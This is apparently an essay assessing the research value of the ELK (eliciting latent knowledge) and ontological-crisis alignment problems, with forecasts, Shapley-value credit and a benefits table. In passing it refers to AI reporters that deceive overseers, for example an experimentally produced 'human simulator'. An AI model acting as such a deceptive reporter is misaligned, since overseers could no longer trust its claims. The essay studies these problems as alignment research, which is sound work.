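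To go further, researchers would have to define the methods that look inside a network, then find a world in which all of them fail. They have no definition of what a network knows, and no methods that succeed on the hard cases and could be studied for a common weakness. The problem of ontological crises is in a worse position, because people don't agree on the right answer for any example more complicated than walking to the end of a corridor.

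Gasarch doubts that ten years without a solution from AI would show that known techniques can't solve a mathematical problem, because AI may have missed a connection between known ideas, and AI companies might stop trying. The inference is even weaker for alignment problems, because far fewer people have tried to solve them.

### When solving the problem isn't the point

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good marker of progress because solving it took new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching.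 A company that announces solution after solution can leave that work undone.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of people to work out what an AI's proof means, as they do with human proofs.

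Both sides agree that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. If they are right, whether anyone solved a problem has always been an imperfect measure of its worth, and it is a worse one now that AI can supply the answer without much explanation.

Alignment researchers want the answer as well. The owners of the SmartVault would be glad to have an honest reporter even if nobody learned anything from building it. But they would probably have to understand why it was honest before they could rely on it. Although a computer can check a proof that no person understands, nothing comparable exists for a reporter's claims about things people can't see.

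### The forecast for 2022

Dated predictions are useful evidence because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution to ELK or "a clear sense of why the problem is hard".

ARC didn't solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but in November 2022 it published two new ideas, mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic estimators. At the time, an optimist could fairly have called them significant progress towards a solution. That description seems less apt now, since ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside.

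The other half of the forecast came closer to being right. By the end of 2022, ARC knew that its plan needed a definition of an explanation. But other plans might not need one, and ARC had no general account of why ELK was hard. I would not call that a clear sense of the difficulty, so the forecast seems to have been wrong, though not badly wrong.

ARC could reasonably disagree, because the forecast is much less precise than the problem it was about. "Optimistic" could mean 60% or 90%, and there is no test for "significant progress". A more precise forecast would have been, say, a 60% chance that by a certain date ARC would have either a strategy that outside readers had failed to break for three months, or a proof that a named family of strategies can't work. Christiano's newer expectation, that ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if its present approach fails,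 is somewhat better, because readers can at least check in 2027 whether ARC has reached a verdict.

A forecast with a clear test can come true and still be misleading in retrospect. Computational Complexity describes how Gasarch has been guessing for twenty years when someone would prove the unique games conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. In 2006 he predicted a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he predicted one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he predicted one by 2046, and the proof came about seven months later. He calls himself "right literally but wrong really" because he had expected it to take 10 to 20 years.

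### What would have happened anyway

A problem's counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Occasionally, past events let us make that comparison. OpenAI released its proof of VP ≠ VNP later on the same day as Anthropic's, so if either company had done nothing, the world would apparently still have had the theorem within hours of when it did.

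It is harder to tell when ELK would have been posed without Christiano and colleagues. They wrote that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years, and claimed credit for a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches and why it seemed difficult. The worry was common enough that it would surely have spread without them. But nobody had turned it into anything like ELK in those ten years, which suggests that the precise version might have taken a while. It may not have taken another ten years, because the field was growing quickly.

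If somebody else would have published a similar report in 2024, ELK's counterfactual value is what people gained by having the problem two years earlier, minus what they would otherwise have achieved with that time. It isn't the value of all the work done on ELK since 2021.

#### Dividing the credit for one idea

Davidad received one of the prizes for earlier proposals in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest. In a comment on ARC's announcement of the first winners, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize as a fair share, and believed that ARC had done so.

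The 25% is a Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could arrive. The chance of the idea arising counts as 1 with both people present. It is 0.5 with Davidad alone and, assuming nobody else would have had the idea, 0 with Viteri's comment alone.

| Order of arrival | Added by Davidad | Added by Viteri |
|---|---|---|
| Davidad, then Viteri | 0.5 | 0.5 |
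| Viteri, then Davidad | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A simpler method would be to ask what would be lost without each person. Without Davidad the whole idea would be lost, and without Viteri half of its chance would be, so the credit adds up to 150%. For the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, this method gives almost no credit to either company. Shapley values always add up to the total, so each company would get half.

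#### Why this doesn't scale to a field

The calculation leaves out ARC, without which there would have been no contest. Suppose Davidad also needed ARC's statement of the problem, so that the chance of the idea is 0 without it. Viteri now adds 0.5 in the two of six orders of arrival where he comes last and nothing in the others, so his average is 1/6, or about 17%. Davidad and ARC get about 42% each. Davidad's share has fallen from 75% to 42%, although he did the same thing, because the calculation now includes an earlier contributor. De Blanc and the others who had raised similar problems could ask to be included too.

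Each new contributor also doubles the number of groups whose value you need. Two people form four groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. Nearly every one of those million values is a guess about a history that never happened. Davidad only had to guess what he would have thought of on his own. To do the same for ELK, somebody would have to guess what the whole field would have done without it and estimate how much safer its research has made AI. The value could even be negative, if the problem drew people away from better work.

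### What is missing from the record

Hilbert chose examples that had worked out. He also said that each age casts some of its problems aside as profitless, but he didn't list any. People writing about alignment are similarly selective when they pick ELK and ontological crises, which are among the few problems that anyone still discusses. A list written in advance would be a fairer sample, and the list of research areas that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 would work well. In 2030 someone could go through every question on it, including those that nobody took up.

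People also reinterpret a problem to fit what came later. Hilbert's story about Kummer is doubtful, because historians have argued that Kummer was mainly interested in higher reciprocity laws, another part of number theory, and that Fermat's problem was a sideline. ARC now describes the problems in its earlier contests as more pedagogical or less central to its research. That may be a fair summary of how things turned out, but the 2021 report called ELK central to many aspects of alignment. De Blanc's paper is easy to read today as an early work on ontology identification, although he was asking how an agent could keep its own goal.

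Avoided mistakes are hard to see because a researcher who drops a bad idea after reading the ELK report doesn't publish a paper about it. If a well-posed problem is useful mainly because it stops people from wasting time, most of its value will be invisible, and so will most of the harm if it leads them to drop good ideas. Someone could measure a little of this by asking researchers to write down their plans before they read a problem statement and again a month later, but as far as I know, nobody has done so.

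### ELK and ontological crises, benefit by benefit

Each entry in the table has the strictest label the evidence allows. "Documented" means a direct record exists, "plausible" means there is a good argument or indirect evidence, and "unknown" means there isn't enough of either.

| Benefit | ELK | Ontological crises |
|---|---|---|
| Testing proposed methods | Documented on paper; unknown how often the test rejects methods that would work in practice | Documented for de Blanc's own procedure; plausible for others |
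| Showing how hard alignment is | Plausible for methods that use only training data; unknown for the whole problem | Unknown |
| Recruiting and focusing researchers | Documented that it focused people; plausible that it recruited some; numbers unknown | Plausible for a few researchers already in the field; unknown for newcomers |
| Guiding money and effort | Documented for ARC's own research; plausible for some funders; unknown whether the choices were better | Plausible for MIRI; otherwise unknown |

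ELK's best-supported benefit is as a test of proposed strategies. The report and the contest left a long public record of specific strategies and the cases where they fail, and experiments have since produced a small-scale human simulator. De Blanc's problem has been less useful as a test. Its most useful test case, which other people developed later, may be the agent that has to make diamond after learning new physics.

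ELK clearly got people's attention, but we can't tell how many of those who stayed in alignment would have been better off working on something else. Soares and Armstrong worked on questions close to de Blanc's, but both were thinking about the goals of advanced AI for other reasons. His paper may have given them something to cite more than it influenced what they worked on.

ELK's influence on research effort is clearest at ARC, which spent years on questions that grew out of it. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The surveyed experts rated ELK's tractability low, which may have steered funders towards other areas, possibly for the better. But nobody has compared what funders chose with what they would have chosen if ARC had never published the report.
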